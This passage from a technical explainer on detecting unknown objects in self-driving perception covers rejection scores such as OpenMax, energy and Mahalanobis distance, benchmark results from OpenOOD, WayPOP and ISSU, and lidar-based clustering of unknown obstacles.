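3. For a new input, measure the distance d to the average of its highest-scoring class. The fitted distribution converts d into a weight between 0 and 1, w = 1 − exp[−(d/λ)^κ], where λ and κ come from the fit. The weight is close to 1 if d is large even compared with the most unusual training examples.
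4. Multiply the class's score by 1 − w, give the amount removed to a new class called "unknown", and apply softmax to all the scores.

The full method adjusts the scores of several of the highest-scoring classes, with smaller adjustments for those ranked lower. It uses a Weibull distribution because extreme value theory shows that the largest values in big samples tend to follow one of three families of distributions, whatever the shape of the overall data. Engineers can therefore model the edge of a class without modelling all of it.

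### The energy score

Weitang Liu and colleagues proposed a simpler score in 2020. It combines the raw scores z of the M known classes into one number, called the energy:

E(x) = −T · ln[exp(z_1/T) + exp(z_2/T) + … + exp(z_M/T)]

The temperature T is usually 1. A higher energy suggests a less familiar input. Unlike softmax confidence, energy depends on the overall level of the scores. For example, the scores (2, 0, 0) and (−8, −10, −10) both give 79% confidence, but their energies are −2.2 and 7.8. A threshold between these energies would reject only the second input.

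Ordinary training does not ensure that unknown objects receive high energy, because its penalty depends only on the gaps between scores. Like confidence, energy can also fail far from the training data, because it keeps falling if the highest score keeps growing. When one score is much higher than the others, energy is almost exactly the negative of that score. Many studies instead use the highest raw score, called the maximum logit.

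### One delivery robot, two scores

Suppose a classifier typically gives pedestrians raw scores of 7 for pedestrian, 2 for cyclist and −2 for car. It gives a delivery robot 7, −1 and 2, in the same order, perhaps because the robot's boxy body looks slightly like a car. These numbers and the settings below are invented.

With T = 1, the robot's energy is −7.01, the same as that of a typical pedestrian. If the system flags energies above −5, it accepts the robot as a pedestrian.

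OpenMax compares all three scores with the typical ones. The differences are 0, −3 and 4, so the distance is √(0 + 9 + 16) = 5. If λ and κ are both 4, the weight w is 0.91, so OpenMax moves 91% of the pedestrian score to "unknown". For simplicity, the calculation adjusts only the top class's score.

| | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Car | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 7 | −1 | 2 | none |
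| Softmax probability | 99.3% | 0.03% | 0.7% | none |
| Score after OpenMax | 0.6 | −1 | 2 | 6.4 |
| OpenMax probability | 0.3% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 98.4% |

OpenMax therefore rejects the robot. The two methods can also disagree in the opposite direction. A pedestrian half hidden by a van might get scores of 4, 1 and −1. The energy is about −4.1, so the system flags the pedestrian as unfamiliar, while OpenMax gives "pedestrian" 61% and "unknown" 23%. The results differ because energy depends mainly on how high the top score is, while OpenMax checks whether the whole pattern of scores is normal for the class.

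### Distance in feature space

In its last step, a network computes class scores from a much longer list of numbers called features. Two images can have similar scores but different features, so some methods compare images by the distance between their features instead of by their scores.

The Mahalanobis distance compares an input's features h with the average features μ_c of each known class and takes the smallest result:

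D²(x) = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The covariance matrix Σ describes how much each feature normally varies within a class and how the features vary together. If one feature normally varies by 1 and another, unrelated one by 5, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to D² in the first and 1 in the second. A variant, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to the average of the entire training set to reduce the influence of variation that has little to do with class.

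The nearest-neighbour method uses the distance from h to its k-th closest training example. It can handle classes that do not form a single cloud around an average, such as a "vehicle" class that contains both motorcycles and lorries. However, the system has to store the features of many training examples and search them for every input.

### Training on outliers

The methods so far can work with an existing classifier. Outlier exposure changes the training itself, by adding pictures of things outside the known classes and teaching the network to be unsure about them:

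loss = average penalty on known examples + α × average penalty on outliers

Known examples receive the usual penalty. The target for outliers is equal probability for every class, which would be one third each if the classes were pedestrian, cyclist and car. The constant α sets how much the outliers count. Engineers can instead put the outliers in a separate class.

Outlier exposure needs a large and varied collection of outliers, which *AP-OOD* (2026) notes is not always available. It can also make a classifier worse at recognising known classes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a small image classifier with and without outliers. Outlier exposure lowered its accuracy by more than 10% on known classes whose appearance had changed. A car's classifier trained this way might be worse at recognising pedestrians in snow,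 even if it is better at rejecting unknown objects such as ladders.

### How much does a better classifier achieve by itself?

Papers on new open-set methods have often reported large gains over softmax confidence. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) investigated whether those gains came from the methods or from better-trained classifiers.

The first tests used the field's standard benchmarks, which contain small images of digits, house numbers, animals, vehicles and other everyday things. In one, the network learns six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and has to reject the other four. Across these benchmarks and three methods, the correlation between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC was 0.95. Some of that correlation may reflect differences between the benchmarks, since an easy set of images can raise both numbers.

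They then tested networks of many designs, all trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, with two sets of 1,000 unknown classes. The correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. Among ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99 for both sets.

Next, they improved the basic classifier by training it for longer, altering the training images in more varied ways and using slightly softened labels. They also replaced softmax confidence with the maximum logit. For a fair comparison, they trained ARPL+CS, a leading open-set method that learns what lies outside each class, with the same improvements. The table shows AUROC on two of the benchmarks.

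| Method | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, as earlier papers reported it | 67.7% | 57.7% |
| Softmax confidence, better training | 90.1% | 82.7% |
| Maximum logit, better training | 93.6% | 83.0% |
| ARPL+CS, original training | 91.0% | 78.2% |
| ARPL+CS, better training | 93.9% | 82.5% |

Across all six benchmarks, the maximum logit and the improved ARPL+CS differed by an average of 0.03 percentage points. Most of ARPL+CS's apparent advantage had come from comparing it with a poorly trained classifier.

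Both approaches still had difficulty with unknown classes that resembled the known ones. In a new benchmark, Vaze and colleagues sorted unknown bird species by how many visible attributes, such as bill shape, they shared with the known species. The maximum logit's AUROC was 88.3% for the easier species, which shared fewer attributes, and 79.3% for the harder ones. ARPL scored 83.5% and 75.5% without its "CS" part, which needed too much computation to train at this scale. On ImageNet, this version of ARPL did slightly better than the maximum logit, with 74.0% against 72.8% for the harder classes.

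Vaze and colleagues compared only methods that use no extra data, so their experiments don't show how much outlier training can add. Later work also found that better classifiers are not always better at rejection. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 rejection methods on 56 versions of the ResNet-50 network that differed only in their training. Average AUROC rose with accuracy up to about 76%, the level reached by the original training, and then declined slightly. The correlations were weak, at 0.38 below that level and −0.08 above it. Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025), in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, likewise found that later versions of a widely used set of models were more accurate but considerably worse at detecting unknown classes.

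Some modern training techniques, such as blending two training images into one, make unknown classes harder to reject because they squeeze the highest scores into a narrower range, where the scores of known and unknown images overlap more. This is compatible with the results of Vaze and colleagues if the source of a model's accuracy matters. A larger ResNet tends to be better at both classifying known images and rejecting unknown ones, while a new training recipe for the same ResNet may improve one and worsen the other.

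The best rejection method also depends on how the classifier was trained. Krumpl and colleagues attributed 34% of the variation in AUROC to the kind of unknown image and 21% to the particular pairing of network and method. An engineer who retrains a classifier to make it more accurate should therefore test the rejection method again, even if the classes are unchanged.

### Near and far novelty in OpenOOD

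Zhang and colleagues tested about 40 methods under the same rules. The table shows AUROC for classifiers with 200 and 1,000 ImageNet classes. ASH removes or rescales some of the network's features, usually before computing an energy score.

| Method | 200 classes, near | 200 classes, far | 1,000 classes, near | 1,000 classes, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 83.3% | 90.1% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
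| OpenMax | 80.3% | 90.2% | 74.8% | 89.3% |
| Energy | 82.5% | 90.9% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 61.9% | 74.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 82.6% | 88.1% | 77.0% | 86.4% |
| Nearest neighbour | 81.6% | 93.2% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ASH | 82.4% | 93.9% | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| Outlier exposure | 84.8% | 89.0% | not tested | not tested |

With 1,000 classes, ASH beat softmax confidence by more than 10 points for far novelty but by only about 2 for near novelty. Special methods thus help more when the unknown object looks very different from the known classes. No method was best on every test. Among methods that need no retraining, nearest neighbour scored highest on near novelty for CIFAR-10, with 90.6%, but it did worse than softmax confidence on near novelty for ImageNet.

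Outlier exposure had the highest near score in the 200-class test, but its far score was below that of softmax confidence. This may be because its outliers came from the other 800 ImageNet classes, which probably resemble the near test images more than the far ones. Zhang and colleagues did not test it with all 1,000 classes, partly because it was hard to find outliers that did not overlap with the test images.

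The gap between near and far results partly from how the researchers built the test. For ImageNet, they grouped the unknown images by how hard they were for existing methods to detect, because similarity is hard to define across 1,000 classes. In the first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), the far images also differed visibly in style from the known ones, so a method could score well by detecting the style. Detecting style would not help a car tell a delivery robot from a pedestrian when the same camera films both in the same light.

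Recent networks do well on some of these tests but still struggle to reject unknown classes that resemble known ones. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 scores on a large network, EVA02-L, with the threshold set to accept 95% of known images. With the best score for each collection, the network wrongly accepted 1.2% of unknown plants, 16.9% of the images in NINCO (one of OpenOOD's near collections), and 65.0% of the images in the paper's own collection.

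The collection consists of 655 mislabeled pictures from ImageNet's validation set that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, labeled "electric ray". The best of eight classifiers still accepted 64.4% of these pictures. The collection is harder than a random sample of near unknowns because human checkers had missed the error in every picture. The result still shows that current methods can do poorly when an unknown object closely resembles a known one.

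### Do these methods answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that better scores will not solve the problem, because the scores do not measure whether an input comes from an unknown class. Feature distances measure whether the input's features are unusual, and confidence or energy measures how clearly it fits one of the known labels.

A classifier only has to learn features that separate its known classes. Li and colleagues trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training didn't require it to tell dogs from cats, and it gave both nearly the same features. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

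Uncertainty about the label can also be misleading, because an ordinary ImageNet picture that shows several objects may fit several classes, which makes the classifier unsure even though everything in the picture is familiar. When Li and colleagues tested how well scores based on the classifier's outputs separated such pictures from pictures of unknown classes, the AUROC was only around 60%.

A generative model, which estimates how probable each input is under the training data, can flag the wrong inputs because a rare input need not be an unknown one. In an example from Li and colleagues, each input is one number. Known inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unknown inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Among known inputs, −3 is rarer than 2, so a perfect model of the known data would flag −3 first. Yet if known and unknown inputs are equally common, −3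 is about 3,000 times as likely to be known as unknown, while 2 is about 7 times as likely to be unknown as known.

Bayes' rule shows what is missing:

P(unknown | x) / P(known | x) = [p(x | unknown) / p(x | known)] × [P(unknown) / P(known)]

The training data can help estimate p(x | known), but not p(x | unknown). Any method must therefore rely on an assumption, even an implicit one, about what unknown objects look like. Li and colleagues call for methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, but do not supply one that avoids this difficulty.

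Despite their argument, the existing scores are still useful. An AUROC above 90% for far novelty is informative even if the score measures something else, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the methods sometimes do reasonably well. Bigger networks and more varied training data also help, because a network that has learned to distinguish many animals is more likely to have features that separate dogs from cats. According to *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out of Distribution* (2025), plain nearest-neighbour distance performs about as well as more complex methods when it uses features from the foundation model DINOv2.

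Li and colleagues reply that larger models still do not fully separate known from unknown classes. They trained a simple linear classifier on the features of both known and unknown images, which gives it information that a real system lacks. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, its AUROC was more than 5 points short of perfect on a difficult dataset. They call this error irreducible, but a more flexible classifier might separate the same features better. Ordinary rejection methods did worse than the linear classifier, so they were not using all the information in the features.

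In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) attributes some failures to faulty tests. In one test with office documents, a rejection method had an AUROC of 32.6%, worse than guessing. The supposedly unknown class, memos, had been in the training data, so the method was right to treat memos as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos and retrained the model, the AUROC was 91.1%. Even in the corrected tests, though, methods without labelled unknowns could not match a classifier that had seen them, which could usually separate unknowns from known classes almost perfectly.

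Rozumnyi and colleagues found a similar gap with vision-language models, which measure how well an image matches a written name. They gave one such model, SigLIP2-g, the names of the 1,000 known classes and of other things, and rejected images that matched the other names better. The model wrongly accepted 68.9% of the unknown images when the other names came from a general dictionary, 51.3% when a language model suggested close relatives of each known class, and only 6.0% when the list included the correct names of the unknown objects. The model could therefore tell the objects apart when given their names, but the correct name for a new kind of road user may not exist when engineers write the list.

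### Why tuning on one set of unknowns may fail on the next

Engineers often use examples of unknown objects to choose a threshold. Suppose that novelty scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 for known objects and on 4 for far unknowns, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of about 2.4 catches 95% of the far unknowns and wrongly flags only 0.9% of known objects. If near unknowns then appear with scores centred on 1.5 and the same standard deviation, that threshold catches only about 20% of them. Lowering it enough to catch 95% would wrongly flag 56% of known objects.

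Setting the threshold on known objects alone avoids this dependence, but then nobody knows what share of unknown objects it will catch. The false-alarm rate can also change if known objects look different. When Zhang and colleagues added blurred, restyled and newly collected pictures of known classes to the test, all the methods they examined had significant difficulty.

Choosing better features does not solve the problem either. Li and colleagues found that limiting the Mahalanobis distance to the features most useful for a particular set of unknowns raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But features chosen for one ImageNet collection made the method worse at detecting unfamiliar textures and wildlife. Textures and unfamiliar animals may differ from known objects in unrelated ways.

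Outlier training depends on its examples in the same way. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and to put cups and skyscrapers in an extra "unknown" class. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines. Similarly, a perception model trained with litter bins and traffic cones as outliers might learn to reject a roadside cabinet but still label someone on a monowheel "pedestrian".

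Benchmarks can hide this weakness if the outliers used in training are too similar to those in the test. In the first version of OpenOOD, some classes appeared in both, which Zhang and colleagues point out turned part of the test into ordinary classification. The new version keeps the two sets of classes separate, but its CIFAR-10 test still draws some of its near unknowns from Tiny ImageNet and its training outliers from other ImageNet classes. Outlier exposure's AUROC of 94.8% on those near unknowns may therefore overstate how well the method would work on objects from an unrelated source.

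## The WayPOP test of unknown objects in Waymo street scenes

Tests such as OpenOOD show a classifier one picture at a time and check whether it rejects the unknown ones. A car's camera records a whole street, in which an unknown object may fill less than 1% of the image, so the model has to find the object as well as flag it. Segmentation models, which are used for this task, label every pixel.

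Testing how models handle unknown objects requires street images containing such objects, which are rare in ordinary recordings and dangerous to place in live traffic. Mohan, Luz and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *WayPOP* by inserting about 670 computer-generated 3D objects into real recordings from Waymo's cars. Earlier benchmarks staged unknown objects, pasted them into photographs or found images of them online, and each approach distorted the results differently.

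### Staged, pasted and found objects

For *Lost and Found*, Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016) placed 37 kinds of obstacle, including a pallet and a football, on the road and filmed them from a car. The objects and their shadows are real, but the obstacles cover only about 0.1% of the pixels and the streets are unusually quiet. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) describes the streets as small residential streets, industrial areas and large car parks. The dataset also counts children and bicycles as hazards, although both are known classes in Cityscapes, the collection of European street images on which most such models train.

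Blum and colleagues removed the children and bicycles for their own benchmark, and also pasted cows, sofas and other objects onto Cityscapes images. Pasting takes little effort and allows great variety, but a model may react to traces of the editing instead of the object. In one collection, the researchers planned to replace the pasted objects every three months. Between March and June 2019, they also improved the blending, for example by adding motion blur. The pixel-level average precision of their own method fell from 78.9 to 41.9. Every score based on the network's internal features fell, while all the others held steady or rose, so the feature-based scores had probably been reacting partly to the editing.

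On the real *Lost and Found* images, the same method scored 4.3. Comparing this with its score on pasted objects exaggerates the difference between the two kinds, because high scores are harder to reach when objects are small. Random guessing scored 0.3 on the real images and 2.6 on the pasted ones from March.

For *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) collected 100 street photographs from the web, showing 26 kinds of unknown object, such as animals and unusual vehicles, and assembled 327 images of staged obstacles. The web photographs are real and come from all over the world, but the unknown objects in them are often prominent. They fill about 14% of the pixels, compared with 0.12% in the staged images.

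Large objects dominate any score that counts pixels. If an image contains an elephant of 99,000 pixels and a dog of 1,000, a model that finds only the elephant finds 99% of the unknown pixels but half of the animals. The best method that Chan and colleagues tested on the web photographs had an average precision of 85.5. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed regions and false alarms and weights small and large regions equally, was only 34.5.

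Pixel scores on these photographs are now close to the maximum, with Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) reporting an average precision of 96.6 in *LARAD*. Scores for whole regions remain much lower, at 48.7 for the method in *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026). A car has to detect each object as a whole to track it, so *OoDIS* (2024) added separate labels for each object to some of the older images. Chan and colleagues warn that their benchmark "cannot certify fitness for real-world deployment".

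### Putting a trampoline into a Waymo recording

WayPOP starts from 20 driving sequences that Waymo published, each filmed by five cameras at once. Mohan and colleagues inserted objects in four steps:

1. They took 3D models from Objaverse, a large public collection, and removed those that resembled known classes or were implausibly small. A language model helped to screen part of the collection, and people made the final selection.
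2. They used the car's lidar data to find flat, visible ground, and fixed each object to one spot in the 3D scene. Small objects went near the car and large ones farther away.
3. Graphics software drew each object from the viewpoint of every camera, with lighting that roughly matched the recorded weather and position of the sun. The researchers hid the parts that real things would block from view, then adjusted the colours to the surroundings.
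4. The software recorded the outline and identity of each object in every image.

Unlike a flat picture pasted into each frame, an inserted trampoline therefore changes size and perspective correctly as the car passes, and keeps the same identity when it moves from one camera's view to another's.

The benchmark has 980 tracks of unknown objects and 53,452 outlines, or masks, in 21,300 camera images. The main test set, WayPOP-v1, draws on 270 objects, including guitars, cupboards and alligators. A second set, WayPOP-XL, draws on a more varied group of about 400, including wooden crates, four-legged robots and dragons. In both sets, the typical object is about a metre across. All the images come from the same 20 sequences, so there are far fewer street scenes than the number of images suggests.

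### Panoptic quality

The models have to assign each pixel to one of 22 known classes or to "unknown", and to separate individual objects. The main score is panoptic quality, which Kirillov, He and colleagues (2018), in *Panoptic Segmentation*, defined as the product of two others:

panoptic quality = segmentation quality × recognition quality

A predicted region matches a real object if it has the right label and their overlap is greater than 0.5. Predicted regions cannot overlap one another, so each object can have at most one match. Segmentation quality is the average overlap of the matched pairs. Recognition quality measures how many objects the model found, with a penalty for errors:

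recognition quality = found / (found + ½ × missed + ½ × false finds)

The best recognition quality for unknown objects in WayPOP-v1 was 43.4%. A model would score about the same if it found 40 of 100 unknown objects, missed 60 and made 44 false finds. Misses and false finds each count half, so its recognition quality would be 40 / (40 + 30 + 22), or 43.5%. If the matched regions overlapped the real objects by 80% on average, its panoptic quality would be 0.8 × 43.5%, or about 35%.

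Readers cannot tell from the published score how many of the errors were missed objects and how many were false finds. A model that found 28 objects, missed 72 and made one false find would also score about 43%, as would one that found 80, missed 20 and made 189 false finds. The second would detect far more obstacles, but a car using it might brake constantly.

WayPOP-v1 contains about 2.5 unknown objects per image, so in the example with 44 false finds, the model would make about one false find per image. That would be far too many on an ordinary drive.

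Panoptic quality can also be too harsh as a measure of safety. If a model marks only the top 45% of a cupboard as unknown, the overlap is too small for a match, so the test counts both a missed object and a false detection. A planner could still use that region to avoid the cupboard. A cupboard labelled "car" also counts as a missed unknown object, even though a planner could avoid it too. The score combines detecting an object with flagging it as unfamiliar, so it does not show which of the two failed.

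Even people do not reach 100% panoptic quality. Kirillov and colleagues compared two annotators' independent labels for the same 30 Cityscapes images and measured a panoptic quality of 69.7%. WayPOP uses different images and classes, so this figure is not a target for it.

### How the open-set models did

Mohan and colleagues trained four open-set models on Waymo's ordinary street images. U3HS uses uncertainty to find unknown regions, Mask2Anomaly and RbA detect regions that fit none of the known classes, and PoDS has a separate branch for unknown objects. They also trained all the models except U3HS on outliers from COCO photographs. COCO includes chairs and suitcases, so some of the inserted objects may have resembled those outliers.

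The table shows panoptic quality for single images, without tracking. ODISE, in the last row, is an open-vocabulary model.

| Model | Known classes, v1 | Unknown objects, v1 | Known classes, XL | Unknown objects, XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoDS | 45.1% | 34.6% | 44.2% | 31.1% |
| RbA | 45.3% | 31.9% | 44.4% | 29.1% |
| Mask2Anomaly | 46.9% | 27.5% | 45.8% | 26.1% |
| U3HS | 32.8% | 9.3% | 32.1% | 13.2% |
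| ODISE | 24.1% | 30.9% | 24.4% | 23.6% |

PoDS did better on unknown objects than the other methods tested. When it found one, it usually outlined it well, with a segmentation quality of 79.8%. Its main weakness was recognition, with some mix of missed objects and false detections. Its average score across the 22 known classes was only about 10 points higher than its score for unknown objects, but those classes include lane markings and poles as well as cars and pedestrians.

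The choice of streets and objects could easily change the order of models with similar scores. RbA scored 31.9% on the main test set but at most 22.7% on the validation set, six clips that the researchers had set aside for choosing settings. That difference of at least 9 points is much larger than the 2.7 points between PoDS and RbA.

RbA's settings mattered less. Across nine combinations of rejection threshold and minimum region size on the validation set, its score for unknown objects ranged from 18.7% to 22.7%. The minimum size still matters for safety, because the model discards every unknown region below it, which may include distant obstacles. RbA discarded regions smaller than 200 pixels, and Mask2Anomaly discarded those smaller than 1,024 pixels, the area of a 32 × 32 square.

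### Searching for "road debris"

Open-vocabulary models do not need a fixed list of classes, so they seem well suited to unknown objects. They compare regions of an image with written prompts and can search for anything a user can name. Nobody can name every obstacle in advance, so Mohan and colleagues prompted the models with the names of the known classes and ten general phrases, such as "road debris", "lost cargo" and "fallen object".

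Four of the five models scored 1.0% or less on unknown objects. Three of them first use a classifier trained on a fixed list of classes to separate objects from background. They compare only the regions classified as objects with the prompts, so they may discard a guitar on the road as background before comparing it with "road debris". In a simpler test that skipped this filtering, models of this type often located the unknown objects.

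The fourth, OpenWorldSAM, uses the prompt itself to find the region. It scored 1.0%, probably because a phrase like "foreign object" gives little information about what to look for.

A version of ODISE trained on image captions instead of class labels scored 30.9%, close to the best open-set models. The captions seem to have taught it a more general notion of an object. A version trained on labels discarded unknown objects, as the other models did. The caption-trained version was much worse than PoDS at known classes, but the comparison is uneven because PoDS had trained on Waymo's images and ODISE had not.

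ODISE's result also depended heavily on the wording of the prompts:

| Prompts for unknown objects | Unknown objects | Known classes |
|---|---|---|
| "unknown object" | 7.7% | 24.1% |
| "foreign object" | 12.4% | 24.2% |
| "unknown object" and three similar phrases | 17.4% | 24.3% |
| "object", "thing", "item", "entity" | 17.7% | 24.0% |
| "road hazard", "road debris", "fallen object", "obstacle" | 23.3% | 24.4% |
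| All ten phrases | 30.9% | 24.1% |

The best prompt wording scored four times as high as the worst. Mohan and colleagues chose the ten phrases on the validation set rather than picking the best from the test results. But an engineer who checked only the known classes would have seen no difference between the prompts.

On WayPOP-XL, ODISE's score fell by about a quarter, to 23.6%, while PoDS's fell by about a tenth. The researchers suggest that ODISE benefited from the more recognisable objects in WayPOP-v1. This fits the earlier finding by Rozumnyi and colleagues that a vision-language model rejected unknown objects far better when given their correct names. But ODISE's prompts did not name the objects in either set, and WayPOP-XL also includes three more driving sequences, so other explanations are possible.

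### Following an unknown object over time

A self-driving car has to recognise that a cupboard in one image is the same cupboard in the next. Without a continuous track, it cannot tell whether an object is moving, as the Tempe crash showed. WayPOP measures this tracking with association quality, which is 100% if every object keeps one identity throughout. A tracker that outlines an object perfectly but changes its identity halfway through scores about 50% for that object.

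Using masks from PoDS, the tracking program DEVA scored 23.9% for association quality on unknown objects across the five cameras. It scored even lower on known objects, at 11.4%, so unfamiliarity was not the only difficulty.

Mohan and colleagues then supplied perfect masks and classes to see how much of the problem came from segmentation. Association quality across the five cameras rose to 61.6% for unknown objects and 43.5% for known ones. They ran a similar test with the front camera alone, with and without a rule that used the fact that the inserted objects never move:

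| Tracker, with perfect masks | Known objects | Unknown objects | Unknown objects, with the "never move" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEVA | 78.6% | 59.9% | 68.4% |
| SAM 3.1 | 77.7% | 32.4% | 60.0% |

The trackers performed poorly partly because the car's own movement shifts objects in the image. For a typical unknown object, the masks in two successive images overlapped by only 15%. The rule helped by calculating each object's position on the ground and rejoining broken tracks at the same spot.

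A real car could also correct for its own movement, but it could not assume that every unknown object was stationary. Uber's software assumed that objects labelled "other" were stationary, which was wrong in Tempe. A broken track may do little harm when the object is a cupboard, as long as the car keeps detecting it, but with a delivery robot the car could lose the evidence that the robot is about to enter the lane.

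### Do the inserted objects look too artificial?

The old problem with pasted objects partly remains. Mohan and colleagues tested two models on a development version of WayPOP-v1 while making the insertion more realistic step by step.

| Version of the images | RbA, unknown objects | Mask2Anomaly, unknown objects |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rendering | 38.0% | 38.4% |
| With matched lighting | 33.3% | 29.4% |
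| With parts hidden behind real things | 32.4% | 27.8% |
| With adjusted colours | 29.9% | 24.3% |

Scores for known classes fell by less than one point, so the models had probably been relying at least partly on visual flaws to find the inserted objects. Some of the decline may instead have occurred because an object that blends into its surroundings or stands partly behind a car is harder to find, even in a real photograph. The final images still lack fully realistic shadows and reflections, so the published scores may be somewhat too high for real objects of the same kind.

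Training can encourage the same shortcut. Mu and colleagues argue that models trained with pasted objects learn to detect unfamiliar textures instead of things in the wrong place, such as a rubbish bin in a traffic lane. They made training images by moving street objects onto the road within Cityscapes images. Their model did well on most benchmarks but scored 77.8 on the real obstacles in Fishyscapes, compared with 93.6 for the best competitor. They attribute the gap to those obstacles being very small.

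### What WayPOP leaves out

WayPOP tests unknown obstacles but not unknown road users, because the inserted objects never move. A model that finds a crate on the road might still label an e-scooter rider "pedestrian". The researchers widened this gap by removing objects that resembled known classes, which also excluded many unknown kinds of object that are similar to known ones. The prompts list "wheelchair" and "shopping cart" under the known class "stroller", so an open-vocabulary model that recognised either one would treat it as known.

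Placing small objects close to the car probably made them easier to find, while random orientations may have made some objects harder to recognise. Dragons and asteroids add variety, but scores on them provide little evidence of how often a car would miss a fallen ladder.

The results also do not measure how well Waymo's own cars detect unknown objects. The models are research systems that mostly use cameras alone, and three of the four open-set models use the older ResNet-50 network. In one experimental design, adding lidar to RbA raised its score for unknown objects modestly, from 31.9% to 34.1%, but a commercial system could combine its sensors very differently. No vehicle had to respond to the objects, so the benchmark cannot show whether a detection would come early enough to brake.

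### Real objects on Indian roads

The ISSU dataset offers a comparison using images with no inserted objects. In *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*, Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues labelled images from crowded Indian roads. The unknown objects include animals, tyres, piles of stones and deep potholes, all on the road or within about two metres of it. One test set has 980 images from the same sources as the training data, and another has 1,140 labelled images from dashcam videos.

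RbA, trained with extra outliers, had these results over individual pixels:

| Training images | Test images | Average precision | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian roads | Indian roads, similar cameras | 79.1 | 3.9% |
| Indian roads | Indian roads, dashcam | 37.7 | 29.4% |
| Cityscapes | Indian roads, better cameras | 56.4 | 80.7% |
| Cityscapes | Indian roads, dashcam | 24.6 | 91.6% |

When trained on European streets, the model had to wrongly flag most of the known pixels to catch 95% of the unknown ones. Results also differed greatly with the dashcam, but its videos show different scenes, so the camera may not be the only cause.

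Poor light had a similar effect on false alarms. In the test images from similar cameras, RbA's FPR95 was 3.4% in clear daylight but 74.4% at night, at dawn, or in rain or fog. Average precision fell only from 79.6 to 75.4, so an engineer who looked only at average precision would have missed the problem. WayPOP avoids most of these shifts because its open-set models were trained and run on images from Waymo's own cameras.

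The Indian results suggest that the low scores in WayPOP are not due only to computer graphics. Even in daylight, with familiar roads and cameras, RbA's F1 score for whole regions was only 22.1. It did much better on large objects than on small ones. However, Mohan and colleagues report that RbA reached a panoptic quality of 56.5% for unknown objects in PANIC, another collection of real street images. The three datasets use different classes and definitions of an unknown object, so one cannot tell from their scores whether real or inserted objects are harder.

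ISSU also does not test models on auto-rickshaws, the three-wheeled taxis common on Indian roads. They do not belong to any of the 19 Cityscapes classes, but Laskar and colleagues excluded them from the unknown objects because they appear so often. The evaluation ignores their pixels, so a model could label every auto-rickshaw "car", or miss them all, without affecting its score.

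## Detecting obstacles without a class list: lidar, objectness and language models

Wong, Wang and colleagues (2019) argue in *Identifying Unknown Instances for Autonomous Driving* that a vehicle should be able to locate an object without knowing what it is. Their example is a driver who spots a small dark shape on the road and changes lanes before recognising it as a raccoon. Most of the methods tested on street scenes so far start from the known classes and look for whatever fits none of them. The alternative is to look for any solid object in the vehicle's path, whether or not the system later identifies it.

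Lidar suits detecting obstacles without a class list because it measures where surfaces are, whatever they belong to. This may help explain why the lidar-only prototype in Swiss Re's track tests braked for pallets. A camera detector has to learn what objects in general look like, and a language model may add knowledge of things missing from driving datasets.

### Grouping lidar points into objects

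Wong and colleagues, who worked at Uber's self-driving division, trained a network on only four known classes: vehicles, pedestrians, motorbikes and road. It handles everything else in four steps:

1. The network takes five successive lidar scans and gives every point an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Training makes the embeddings similar for points on the same object and different for points on different objects.
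2. A detector proposes known objects, such as cars. The network gives each of them, and the road, a typical embedding called a prototype.
3. Each point joins the prototype that its embedding fits best. If no prototype fits better than a learned minimum, the point is unknown.
4. A clustering algorithm, DBSCAN, links unknown points that are close together and treats each linked group as an object.

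"Close" combines position and embedding:

d² = β × (distance in metres)² + (1 − β) × (difference between embeddings)²

Suppose a delivery robot stands next to a litter bin. Two points on the robot are 0.4 metres apart and their embeddings differ by 0.2. The nearest point on the bin is only 0.3 metres from the robot, but the embeddings differ by 1. With β = 0.5, d is 0.32 for the two points on the robot and 0.74 between robot and bin, so a limit of 0.5 separates the two objects. Distance in metres alone would have linked the robot to the bin first. (These numbers are invented.)

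The network found 71.3% of the 10,127 unknown objects in its main test, where a detection counted only if it overlapped the real object by more than half. In a separate collection of 289 rare objects, including forklifts, tractors and horses, it found 66.5%. The rare objects are the better test, because the training recordings contained many unlabelled roadside objects from which the network could learn what objects outside its known classes usually look like. The drop of only about five percentage points suggests that the grouping carries over to unusual shapes.

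When the researchers used the correct labels to remove all known points, clustering by position alone found 63.9% of the unknown objects. Adding the embeddings raised this to 79.6%.

Wong and colleagues did not measure false alarms because their annotators had labelled only things that could be separate objects. A flag attached to a building, for example, had no label, so counting its detection as a false alarm would have been unfair. A network that detected every bush as an obstacle could have had equally high recall, so the recall figures are weak evidence of how often a car would brake unnecessarily.

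### Fewer false alarms, but still many missed objects

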